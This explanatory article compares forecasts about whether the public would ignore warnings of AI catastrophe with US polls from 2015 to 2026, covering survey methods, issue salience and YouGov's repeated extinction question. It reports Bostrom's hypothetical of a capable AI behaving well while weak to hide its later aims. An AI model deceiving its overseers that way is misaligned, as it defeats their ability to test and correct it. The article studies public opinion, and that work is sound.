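# Forecasts of public indifference to AI catastrophe, compared with polling from 2023 to 2026

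## How opinion about AI catastrophe is measured

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of all or nearly all humans. "AI catastrophe" is a broader term that also covers disasters people would survive, such as a permanent loss of human control over the world's affairs. Specialists had argued about both for years when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) dates AI's rise to the top of media attention to that release.

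Two appeals in the spring of 2023 then put the danger in the headlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its concerns included propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". The CAIS statement, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was a single sentence that dealt only with the risk of extinction from AI. It said that reducing this risk "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and hundreds of others. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from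 AI* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on the reason for going public: people deserve "to know what the stakes are". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, as a sign that the public was coming to agree.

Many pessimists, who think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, expected the public to be indifferent to warnings about it. Many optimists, who think the risk is small or manageable and expect AI to do mostly good, also expected the public to stay calm, or to recover quickly from a brief panic. Testing these forecasts against polls from 2023 to 2026 requires first deciding which poll results would count as indifference.

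### Six things a person may do

Someone who meets the claim that AI could end humanity may do any of the following:

1. have heard of the risk before a pollster mentions it;
2. think it likely;
3. worry about it;
4. support action against it, such as regulation or a pause;
5. rank it among the most important issues;
6. act or vote on it.

Each of these can happen without the next, and some can happen without the one before. For example, a person who puts the odds of extinction at one in a hundred may still want strict rules, because that is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake.

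Pollsters have separate questions for most of the six. To measure awareness, they usually ask people whether they have heard of something. According to the Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its researchers typically open a poll on an unfamiliar topic this way, then report only the opinions of people who had heard of it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, used a much stricter test for *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted as aware only those who listed AI or something like it. This method avoids putting the idea into respondents' heads, but it mixes having heard of the risk with thinking it likely. Someone who knows the arguments about AI but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more probable is counted as unaware.

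A question about the likelihood of AI catastrophe needs to define the catastrophe and set a time limit. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for the probability of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and told respondents to assume that AI companies would continue largely unhindered. Both choices probably raise the estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults in April 2023 about extinction alone, within 10 years and within 50. More than twice as many people thought it at least moderately likely over the longer period.

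Worry is hard to measure. In the same month, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take this question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them. Someone who never thinks about AI could truthfully answer "very concerned" in the second sense, because extinction would be very bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. That question is closer to the ordinary meaning of "worry", but it is not specific to extinction.

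Support for action can itself mean support for a principle or for a specific measure. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the CAIS statement in June 2023, its researchers warned that people who agreed with it might not support the specific policies needed to make AI risk a priority on the scale of pandemics. They also warned that some people might support such policies without accepting the comparison.

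Ruth, a hypothetical poll respondent, has heard about the CAIS statement. She tells a pollster there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100. She is "somewhat concerned" about it and would like a federal agency to test AI systems before companies release them. But when the pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she says the price of groceries. In November she votes for the Senate candidate who talked about groceries, and she doesn't know where either candidate stands on AI.

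Someone can consistently tell a pollster that she worries about AI and also leave it off her list of the country's main problems. A journalist could accurately describe her as worried about AI or as someone to whom it doesn't matter, depending on which answer they report. A forecast that people like her would be indifferent is wrong if it means they wouldn't worry or want rules, but right if it means they wouldn't rank the risk highly or vote on it. A forecast that "nobody will care" is too vague for a poll to refute unless it specifies which of these it means. Real surveys show similarly mixed answers. In the April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 70% wanted a federal regulator for AI, while 72% worried about its effects little or not at all.

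Polls are weak evidence of the last of the six, acting or voting. Researchers who compared survey answers with voting records found that some people who claimed to have voted had not, as the Pew Research Center acknowledges. Elections and laws provide a more direct but imprecise record, since people who vote for a winning candidate may disagree with that candidate on any given issue.

### Salience

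Ranking an issue highly and voting on it both reflect its salience, meaning how much it matters to people when they think about politics or decide how to vote. Salience and people's opinions on an issue can change independently. Keeter's *Polling course overview* gives the example of abortion in 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. Views on whether abortion should be legal hardly changed, but the share of registered voters who called the issue very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August.

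The best-known gauge of salience in the United States is Gallup's most important problem question, which for decades has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that it confuses two things, the importance of an issue and the degree to which it is currently a problem. In a simple version of his model, an issue's claim to be a person's answer is

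b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight the person gives the issue in judging politicians (the weights for all issues add up to 1), S is what the person wants, and Q is the present policy or state of affairs. The respondent names whichever issue has the largest product.

Suppose Ruth gives prices a weight of 0.3 and finds them 6 points from where she wants them on some common scale, while AI has a weight of 0.1 and is 4 points away. Multiplying weight by distance gives prices a score of 1.8 and AI a score of 0.4, so she names prices. If her weight on AI doubled at the expense of a third issue, AI would score 0.8 and she would still name prices. But if inflation eased until prices were only 1 point from what she wanted, they would score 0.3, and AI would score higher even though her view of it had not changed. When few people name AI, it is therefore safe to conclude that most respondents ranked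 another problem higher, but not that they give AI no weight. People are even less likely to name a danger they expect decades from now, because the question is about problems facing the country now.

Rewording the question does not seem to fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that people gave very similar answers when asked for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". Political scientists writing for Good Authority (2024) say the main alternative is to ask people how important each issue is to them personally, but that respondents can then call every issue very important. They add that small groups who care intensely about one subject can sway policy against a larger but less interested majority, as opponents of gun control have done. An issue near the bottom of a national ranking may still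 affect politics if the few people who put it first are organised.

### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. The sample has to be representative, meaning that it resembles the population in the ways that affect the answers. The surest way to get such a sample is to choose people at random. For example, the Pew Research Center randomly selects home addresses from the US Postal Service's list and invites one adult from each household to join its survey panel.

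Some groups are more likely than others to agree to take part in polls, so pollsters correct for this by weighting responses. Suppose college graduates are 40% of adults but 50% of a sample. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2, which restores the true proportions.

Many polls use opt-in panels instead of random samples. Panel members volunteer for online surveys, often for small rewards. Weighting then has to correct for much larger differences between the sample and the public, and it cannot remove people who click through without reading. When Keeter's colleagues at Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison of AI surveys for this reason.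 But excluding them would discard much of the early evidence on extinction, since YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory all used online volunteers. These organisations differ in how carefully they correct for this. Rethink Priorities estimated how answers differed by age, sex, education, party and other traits, then calculated a national figure by weighting those estimates by the known number of Americans with each combination of traits.

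No correction can fix the bias in a sample whose members selected themselves because of the topic. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on AI and extinction. Before the talk began, 93% of the 89 attendees they analysed agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% in a national poll that used the same sentence. Kestin and Soares do not claim that their audience represented the country.

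Even a perfect random sample will miss the truth a little by luck of the draw, and the margin of error expresses how much. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, p is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root of which is about 0.0158, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin does not depend on the country's population, provided that the population is much larger than the sample. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 only halves the margin. The margin is smaller for very small shares, at about 0.6 points if 1% of 1,000 people name AI as the top problem. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. They cover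 only chance error, so a badly worded question would still mislead even if a million people answered it and the margin were tiny.

Results also depend on which population a survey is meant to represent. Some surveys cover all adults, and others cover only registered voters, who are more useful for predicting an election. People who vote tend to be older, and in YouGov's April 2023 poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A sample of voters may therefore show less worry than a sample of all adults taken in the same week.

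Poll results also depend on whether a question is closed, with a fixed list of answers, or open-ended, with people answering in their own words. The Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 presidential election, in which pollsters asked voters what one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. Without a list, 35% named it, and 43% named something that had not been on the list. Seeing AI on a list can also remind people of it, so closed questions tend to show higher figures for AI than open-ended ones. Closed questions have other effects too, including acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

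Polls can show a trend only if they ask identically worded questions of the same population, in the same way and after similar earlier questions. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. The gap probably reflects differences between the questionnaires rather than such a rapid change in opinion. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities had offered more intermediate answers between good and harm.

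Chance alone can also produce a false trend. The margin of error on the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. A change in question wording can have the same effect. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited, and presents the results as a single trend. But Roser notes that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition that the later version lacks. Some of the change since 2021 could come from the new wording.

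## What pessimists and optimists said the public would do

Few people on either side wrote forecasts of public opinion that a pollster could check. Many of the closest passages are about something else, such as how AI researchers would behave or how little fear the writer felt. The passages about the public differ on which of the six responses would be missing. Some pessimists thought hardly anyone outside a small circle would believe the warning. At least one thought people would readily believe it but still rank other problems higher. Several prominent optimists complained that the public was already too frightened.

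### Pessimists before 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is an obvious place to look for a forecast of indifference. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. MIRI linked to the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* on 16 October.

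Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and does nothing. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

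Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of advanced AI approaching but never a signal that everyone accepts, because every sign of progress will be open to dispute. Two years before he helped to achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it so badly, those further away have little chance of agreeing that it is near. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers as evidence that expert estimates are unreliable. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, but when asked about every "task", they gave even odds within 44 years.

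His detailed predictions are about experts. He expects that shortly before AGI arrives, prestigious "heads of major AI research groups will still be writing articles" against worrying about it. He is arguing with researchers and donors who intend to start work on safety once the danger is clear. He compares them to MIRI supporters who planned to give money "next year" and, a year later, were often still planning to.

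Only one sentence forecasts a reaction by the general public: "If there's any general social panic it will be by coincidence". He adds that a Hollywood film would set off any such panic, which would rest on terrible reasoning and focus on "relatively trivial dangers". He does not say how many people will be worried, so the forecast is consistent with a poll in which 70% fear AI or only 5% do. A wave of alarm that followed real advances in AI and centred on extinction would be evidence against it.

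Yudkowsky forecast a lack of agreement about when to act, and people who cite the essay as a prediction of public dismissal misread it. He comes closer to forecasting indifference when he writes that if authorities have already failed to take the subject seriously in several ways at once, "the default expectation is that they will still be saying silly things later". That claim is about governments and other bodies in charge, so the legislative record is a better test of it than a survey.

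The smoke experiment also suggests that polls could reveal worry that people's behavior hides, though Yudkowsky does not make this point. The students who sat still may well have been worried, and a private questionnaire might have shown it. If the public were in the same position over AI, polls would find many people worried but few doing anything, because each would take the others' calm as a cue. To an outside observer, this would look like indifference. Pollsters could partly distinguish it from real indifference by asking people how worried they think everyone else is. Yudkowsky suggests a similar check to his readers, which is to imagine that the whole world shared their estimate and thought it right to act, and see whether their hesitation disappears.

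Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, instead attributed people's calm to their inability, which he shared, to summon the right emotional response to the danger. In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he told the audience that most of them would find his account of how AI could destroy humanity "kind of cool". He described "Death by science fiction" as "fun" and said nobody would enjoy a talk on a coming famine that way.

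This describes how people felt in 2016, and Harris did not say that the feeling would last. People who felt this way may still have believed the argument, since someone can accept each step of it and feel no dread. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, broadened the claim slightly by changing Harris's "we" to "most people" in a summary for the Future of Life Institute. Neither man cited a survey. The closest thing in the talk to a forecast of mass reaction is about alarm rather than indifference. Harris said that mere rumours of a breakthrough "could cause our species to go berserk", because a six-month lead in superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. He was thinking of how Russia or China might respond to news from Silicon Valley.

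Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already described how warnings about AI could stop persuading people. In a scenario from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), early AI systems cause some accidents, and people argue about regulation. Later systems are more capable and have fewer accidents, so observers conclude that smarter AI is safer. They find this persuasive because they have data to support it and only theoretical arguments against it. By the time a research team is close to general intelligence and tests in a sealed environment have gone well, anyone who still predicts disaster has to explain why so many earlier alarmists were wrong. But the good results are misleading, because a sufficiently clever AI would behave well while it was weak, whatever it meant to do later.

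Bostrom used the scenario to illustrate how a sensible-looking process could end badly, and he did not say it would happen. Read as a forecast, the scenario is about belief in the danger, mainly among developers and officials but also in the wider debate. It is consistent with people taking the first warnings seriously for years and then stopping. It would be wrong about opinion if belief in catastrophic risk held steady or rose while AI improved without a major disaster.

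By 2022 some pessimists held a much bleaker view. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow the technology. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, wrote the list in order to argue with it. One reason was that it was practically impossible to convince professors of AI of the risk, "let alone any real fraction of humanity". No clearer forecast of public dismissal turns up in the pessimists' writing from these years, but this one is second-hand, and Grace doesn't name anyone who held it. She also warns that she knew only her own part of a large community. The passage is therefore good evidence that some pessimists expected dismissal, but not of how many did.

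She does name Steven Byrnes, whose forecast was about policy. Byrnes thought that rules meant to slow AGI research would fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses like science and new technology. Research creates jobs and cures diseases, and he expected people to resist having less of it. His forecast contains two predictions. Polls can measure whether voters object to slowing AI down, but only the record of legislation can show whether regulation fails. Byrnes could be wrong about voters and still be right about the laws, for instance if lobbyists defeated a popular bill.

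Under the heading "Convincing people doesn't seem that hard", Grace replied to the fatalists with anecdotes. She used to bring up AI risk with Uber drivers and could not remember ever having trouble discussing it with strangers. A makeup artist gave her a long speech on the dangers of advanced AI. A driver in Santiago agreed with her enthusiastically and showed her his copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book on humanity's future. These anecdotes are weak evidence, since a driver has good reason to agree with a passenger. She also cited a British survey in which only two of eight common visions of AI produced more excitement than concern.

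Grace's explanation of why other pessimists had misjudged the public is more useful. She guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the pessimists, "especially on Twitter". If she was right, the pessimists had spent years arguing with an unrepresentative group of people who had a professional or social stake in the answer, and had assumed that everyone else would be even harder to convince. Grace thought most people had never heard the arguments. Many probably assumed that modern AI systems were programmed in the ordinary way, and might worry more if they learned that developers train them by adjusting vast numbers of connections and do not understand the result.

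Grace did not expect the public to rank AI as the top problem. She wrote that people may not need convincing that there is a problem, but that they don't seem to consider it "the most pressing problem in the world". She distinguished worrying about AI from ranking it above other problems, which hardly anyone else in these texts does. She called herself "pretty non-confident" about all of this, and she was describing attitudes in 2022 more than predicting later ones.

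Her case for slowing AI also did not depend on the public ranking it highly. She argued that opponents of genetic engineering have held it back without needing to understand the details. She also guessed that persuading the ten most relevant AI lab leaders could achieve a decent slowdown. And opinion can change quickly when events force it to, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

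A few months earlier, in June 2022, one pessimist had written that AI risk could become a mainstream topic "in as low as 4 years", especially if progress continued at the pace set by systems such as DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and PaLM, a Google language model. He did not think the public had been all that bad at caring about important ideas. He looked back at this forecast in *My personal apology to Eliezer Yudkowsky for not working on ASI risk* (1 March 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. "Most of the public is still not aware of ASI risk", he wrote, although far more people were than in 2022, including many in San Francisco and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

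He may have judged himself too harshly. He had said four years was the low end, and fewer than four had passed. Newspapers and politicians can also discuss a topic regularly, making it mainstream in that sense, while a large part of the population pays no attention. His verdict is based on his impression of who knows about the risk, not on a survey. He regretted that neither he nor most other people had worked on reaching the public in the meantime.

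### What pessimists wrote once people were listening

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a response to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to the large training runs that produce the most powerful models. Friends had recently told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about extinction risk, they said, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously.

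He contrasted outsiders with the industry. This fits the 2017 essay, in which most of the dismissals come from experts, and suggests that he had formed his low expectations largely by talking to specialists. His evidence about outsiders was a few anecdotes from friends, and it did little to improve his forecast of what governments would do. In a note added on 31 March, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and that he expected "we all die", though he allowed that a lot of people might one day wake up and decide otherwise.

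Other people who took AI risk seriously were less sure that the essay would help. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, argued about it under a post of the same title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). One commenter wrote, "In the end, I expect this will just alienate people", and feared that pessimists would lose the trust of readers who cared about safety but also wanted AI to improve the world.

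Another member sent the essay to four friends who had no connection with the movement or with AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts who thought it possible and favoured slowing development drastically. The second found the danger intuitive and wanted safeguards, but called the essay overwrought. The member acknowledged that the four were not typical TIME readers.

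Another commenter worried about a longer-term "boy who cried wolf" effect. If campaigners frighten the public and AI then keeps advancing for a few years without anything terrible happening, people may decide that the doomsayers overreacted, and the next warning will be harder to deliver. Bostrom's scenario is similar, but here the campaigners help cause the loss of trust by raising the alarm early.

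*AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023) warns that the effort could also backfire by dividing the public over AI risk, as happened with climate change. As the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger and experts came to agree, half of the American public became more sceptical of it. The post, written from the pessimists' side, urges campaigners not to rely on presenting detailed arguments forcefully. If AI risk followed the same pattern, polls would show belief in it splitting along party lines even while the average barely moved.

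In April 2023 pessimists got better evidence than anecdotes when YouGov found that 46% of 1,000 American adults were concerned or very concerned about AI causing human extinction. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists AI among the world's most pressing problems, responded with *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. Its staff called the figure "surprisingly high" and suggested that they might no longer need to worry, as they had for ten years, about "sounding like ‘sci fi’" when they discussed the subject.

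That remark is useful evidence that an expectation affected what people did. An organisation that chose its words for a decade to avoid sounding absurd must have expected many listeners to find the idea absurd. But it may have feared ridicule from the educated readers it was advising rather than from the general public. The staff also qualified the number, writing "if we take the results at face value" and noting that respondents were more concerned about some other threats than about AI.

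The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), published that January, contains the most explicit admission of surprise. It said the public and policymakers had been "more receptive to arguments about existential risk from AGI than we expected". It cited Yudkowsky's essay, which had been TIME's most visited page for a week, and his February 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, which had also been received better than expected. It also described a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. MIRI's chief executive, who was there, wrote that the institute would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of 2023.

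MIRI had something at stake in this judgement. Yudkowsky and two others had founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to the dangers around 2003. For most of the next two decades it worked on building a community and then on technical research, and aimed its outreach at specialists. Now it made policy and public communication a higher priority than research, partly because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. But it would hardly have spent money on reaching the public if it still thought the public unreachable.

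In the statement, MIRI gave little indication of what it had expected beforehand. It could have found people "more receptive than we expected" after forecasting either total dismissal or mild interest, and it did not publish a number to compare with a poll. Its examples also concern readers of a news magazine, listeners to a podcast and members of a legislature, who all had some reason to be paying attention. MIRI thought opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course, and it described policy efforts as very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan looked worse. One of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" in the next one to three years.

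Bostrom went further and began to worry about too much alarm. In late 2023 he spoke of a "social stampede to say negative things about AI", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*. He thought the world was unlikely to ban advanced AI outright, but more likely to do so than ever before, and said it would be tragic if humanity never developed the technology. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, agreed that overshooting was a real risk but thought it "far smaller than the risk of undershooting". Within a year of Grace's essay, the debate among pessimists had shifted from whether anyone could be convinced to whether people might become too alarmed.

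### Optimists

The best-known optimist remarks about extinction are mostly claims about AI rather than forecasts of public opinion, and they could be true even if most people were terrified of it. In his 2016 talk, Harris quoted an unnamed researcher who had compared worrying about AI safety to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The comparison came from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded Google's deep-learning team, and he meant that the danger was too remote for anyone to do useful work on it yet. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea of an AI takeover. He argued that the drive to dominate is a product of human evolution and that intelligent machines would not have it unless someone built it in. The Daily Beast article likewise treats the risks of superintelligence as "purely theoretical".

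Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, addressed the subject more directly in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He called the fear of AI a moral panic, meaning exaggerated alarm about a supposed threat to society, and said that important inventions such as electric light, cars and radio had caused similar panics. He argued that sincere believers in the danger give the panic its moral force, and that businesses that would profit from rules against their competitors exploit it. He wanted to keep the panic from producing bad laws, so he took public alarm seriously as a political force, which is nearly the opposite of forecasting indifference. He did not say how long the alarm would last.

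In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described heads of AI laboratories who were already writing articles to calm readers. By his summary, they thought the public was "panicking prematurely" because people did not realise how much work each advance took.

Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation did make a forecast. Their organisation is a Washington think tank that usually argues against early regulation of new technology, and in May 2023 it published their report *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They argued that fear of a new technology follows a predictable path, the "tech panic cycle". Castro had worked out an earlier version for privacy fears with Alan McQuinn in 2015. It has four stages:

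1. At first few people have heard of the technology, and those who have mostly trust it.
2. Critics raise alarms, journalists and politicians amplify them, and fear climbs to a peak.
3. As people use the technology and see its benefits, the more extreme claims lose credibility and fear declines.
4. The technology becomes ordinary and people move on, apart from occasional smaller scares.

Grady and Castro cited the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema as precedents. They judged that fear of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was still rising, and advised lawmakers to wait until it had subsided before regulating the technology.

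In the theory's third stage, familiarity reduces worry, so worry should fall as more people use AI, and it should fall first among those who use it most. This prediction can be checked against polls, but the theory includes no timetable for its stages. If worry is still rising after three years, a supporter can reply that the peak has not yet come, so no one can show that the theory is wrong without first setting a deadline for the peak.

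The choice of precedents is a bigger weakness, because anyone who studies inventions now regarded as harmless will find that people stopped fearing them. Grace's essay, written a few months earlier with a different aim, lists technologies that she thinks would have progressed much further or been used much more without safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Public unease about these did not simply fade. A defender of the cycle could answer that few people ever handle a reactor or a cloned embryo, whereas they use chatbots at home, as they did phonographs. That is a fair reply about chatbots, but using one every day teaches a person little about whether a future superintelligence would be safe, so familiarity might reduce fear of the product without reducing fear of extinction.

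Castro and Bostrom expected much the same behaviour from the public. In both accounts, people see AI working well, conclude that the alarmists were wrong, and calm down. Castro thinks the experience justifies the calm, while Bostrom thinks it could be a trap. A poll showing that worry had faded would support both accounts of the public but would not help decide which man was right about AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the public to recover even more quickly. In remarks around the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2024, he suggested that AGI's arrival would startle people briefly and that they would then get on with their lives. He also thought AGI would change the world much less than most people supposed. He reasoned that people adapt quickly, as they had after GPT-4's release, when they were astonished but soon began complaining about the model's shortcomings.

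Altman's forecast is about how people react to an achievement, so it is not a direct prediction about extinction warnings. "Getting on with their lives" is also ambiguous. People can go to work and buy groceries as usual and still be worried, as most people who fear nuclear war do. If he meant that daily behaviour would hardly change, he could be right even if every poll found deep concern. If he meant that the worry itself would pass, repeated surveys should show a brief rise, then a return to the earlier level. He was speaking more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so he had already seen the first round of public reaction.

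### The forecasts and what would refute them

The table leaves out texts with no forecast of public reaction, including Harris's remarks on emotional response and the texts by Andreessen, LeCun and Ng. The fourth column uses the six responses from awareness to voting.

| Claim | Author | Date | Response concerned | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings lose credibility as AI becomes more capable and appears safer | Bostrom | 2014 | Thinking it likely | Belief in the risk holds or rises while AI improves without a disaster |
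| Any general panic will be a coincidence and will focus on minor dangers | Yudkowsky | October 2017 | Worry | Widespread alarm about extinction that follows real advances in AI |
| AI risk could be a mainstream topic in as little as four years | Writer of *My personal apology to Eliezer Yudkowsky for not working on ASI risk* | June 2022 | Awareness | Strictly nothing, since he said "can"; low awareness in mid-2026 would count against it |
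| Convincing any real share of humanity is practically impossible | Unnamed pessimists, reported by Grace | By December 2022 | Thinking it likely | A large share of the public takes the risk seriously |
| Regulation to slow AGI research would fail because voters and politicians like research | Byrnes, quoted by Grace | By December 2022 | Support for action | Most voters favour slowing AI (for his reason); laws that slow it (for his conclusion) |
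| People accept the danger readily but do not rank it first | Grace | December 2022 | Worry and ranking | Most people reject the danger, or name it as the top problem |
| Calls for a total shutdown will alienate people | A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post | Spring 2023 | Support for action | People who hear such calls become no less willing to support safety measures |
| After a few quiet years people may decide that the warnings were exaggerated | Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post | Spring 2023 | Thinking it likely and worry | Worry persists through years without a disaster |
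| Forceful argument could polarise the public, as with climate change | *AI scares and changing public beliefs* | 2023 | Thinking it likely | Supporters of different parties keep similar views despite heavy campaigning |
| Fear of generative AI will peak and then fade with familiarity | Grady and Castro | May 2023 | Worry | Worry stays high or grows as use becomes common |
| Alarm could grow into a ban on advanced AI, though this is unlikely | Bostrom, reported by The Daily Beast | Late 2023 | Support for action | Little support for a lasting ban, even as concern grows |
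| People will be startled briefly by AGI and then carry on | Altman | January 2024 | Worry or action, depending on the reading | Worry or changed behaviour that lasts long after AGI arrives |

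## Polls on worry about human extinction, 2015 to 2026

A 2015 Monmouth University poll found that 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. This evidence against public indifference was available before Yudkowsky published his fire-alarm essay in 2017 and before Grace reported, in 2022, the view that hardly anyone could be convinced.

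Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, in telephone interviews with 805 adults, and the share had risen 11 points to 55%. Chance alone rarely produces a rise that large between samples of this size. ChatGPT had been out for about two months, but the open letter calling for a pause and the CAIS statement had not yet appeared, so they cannot explain the majority. Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves may have contributed, since it leads people to imagine an independent machine before they answer.

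Two polls later in 2023 found higher figures than Monmouth's January poll, but they measured belief in a possible threat rather than worry, so they do not show that worry rose. In May, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online, and 61% said that AI could threaten humanity's future, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The Center for AI Safety cited this poll when it published the CAIS statement. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 voters, and 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

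### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov has the most useful series because it has kept almost the same wording since spring 2023. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The question is demanding because it specifies the worst outcome and uses "will" where Monmouth used "could".

YouGov surveyed 20,810 adults for *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) on 3 April, less than a week after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, the same share that surprised the staff of 80,000 Hours. Another 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November 2023, 43% were concerned.

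The share of Americans worried about human extinction then fell further, to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults conducted between 27 November and 3 December 2024 and reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The survey is probably YouGov's, since the wording and dates match its series. The share was 37% in March 2025 but back to 43% by the end of June, in a sample of 1,112 (YouGov, 2025). It reached 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that YouGov (2026) carried out between 31 March and 2 April.

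Worry on this question fell by about ten points after April 2023 but had recovered nearly all of that loss three years later. The recovery is too large to be chance, because it exceeds the margin of error on the difference between the late-2024 and 2026 polls, which is between five and six points. The polls up to March 2025 gave reason to think that the alarm of 2023 was fading. Worry about extinction also moved with general opinion about AI. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

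Differences between the 2023 and 2026 questionnaires could explain some of the recovery in worry. YouGov's 2023 figures come from short one-day polls, whereas in the 2026 survey the extinction question came after more than two dozen others about AI, including a set on deepfakes, harmful weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. People who have just considered ten ways AI might go wrong may be more likely to say that extinction concerns them too.
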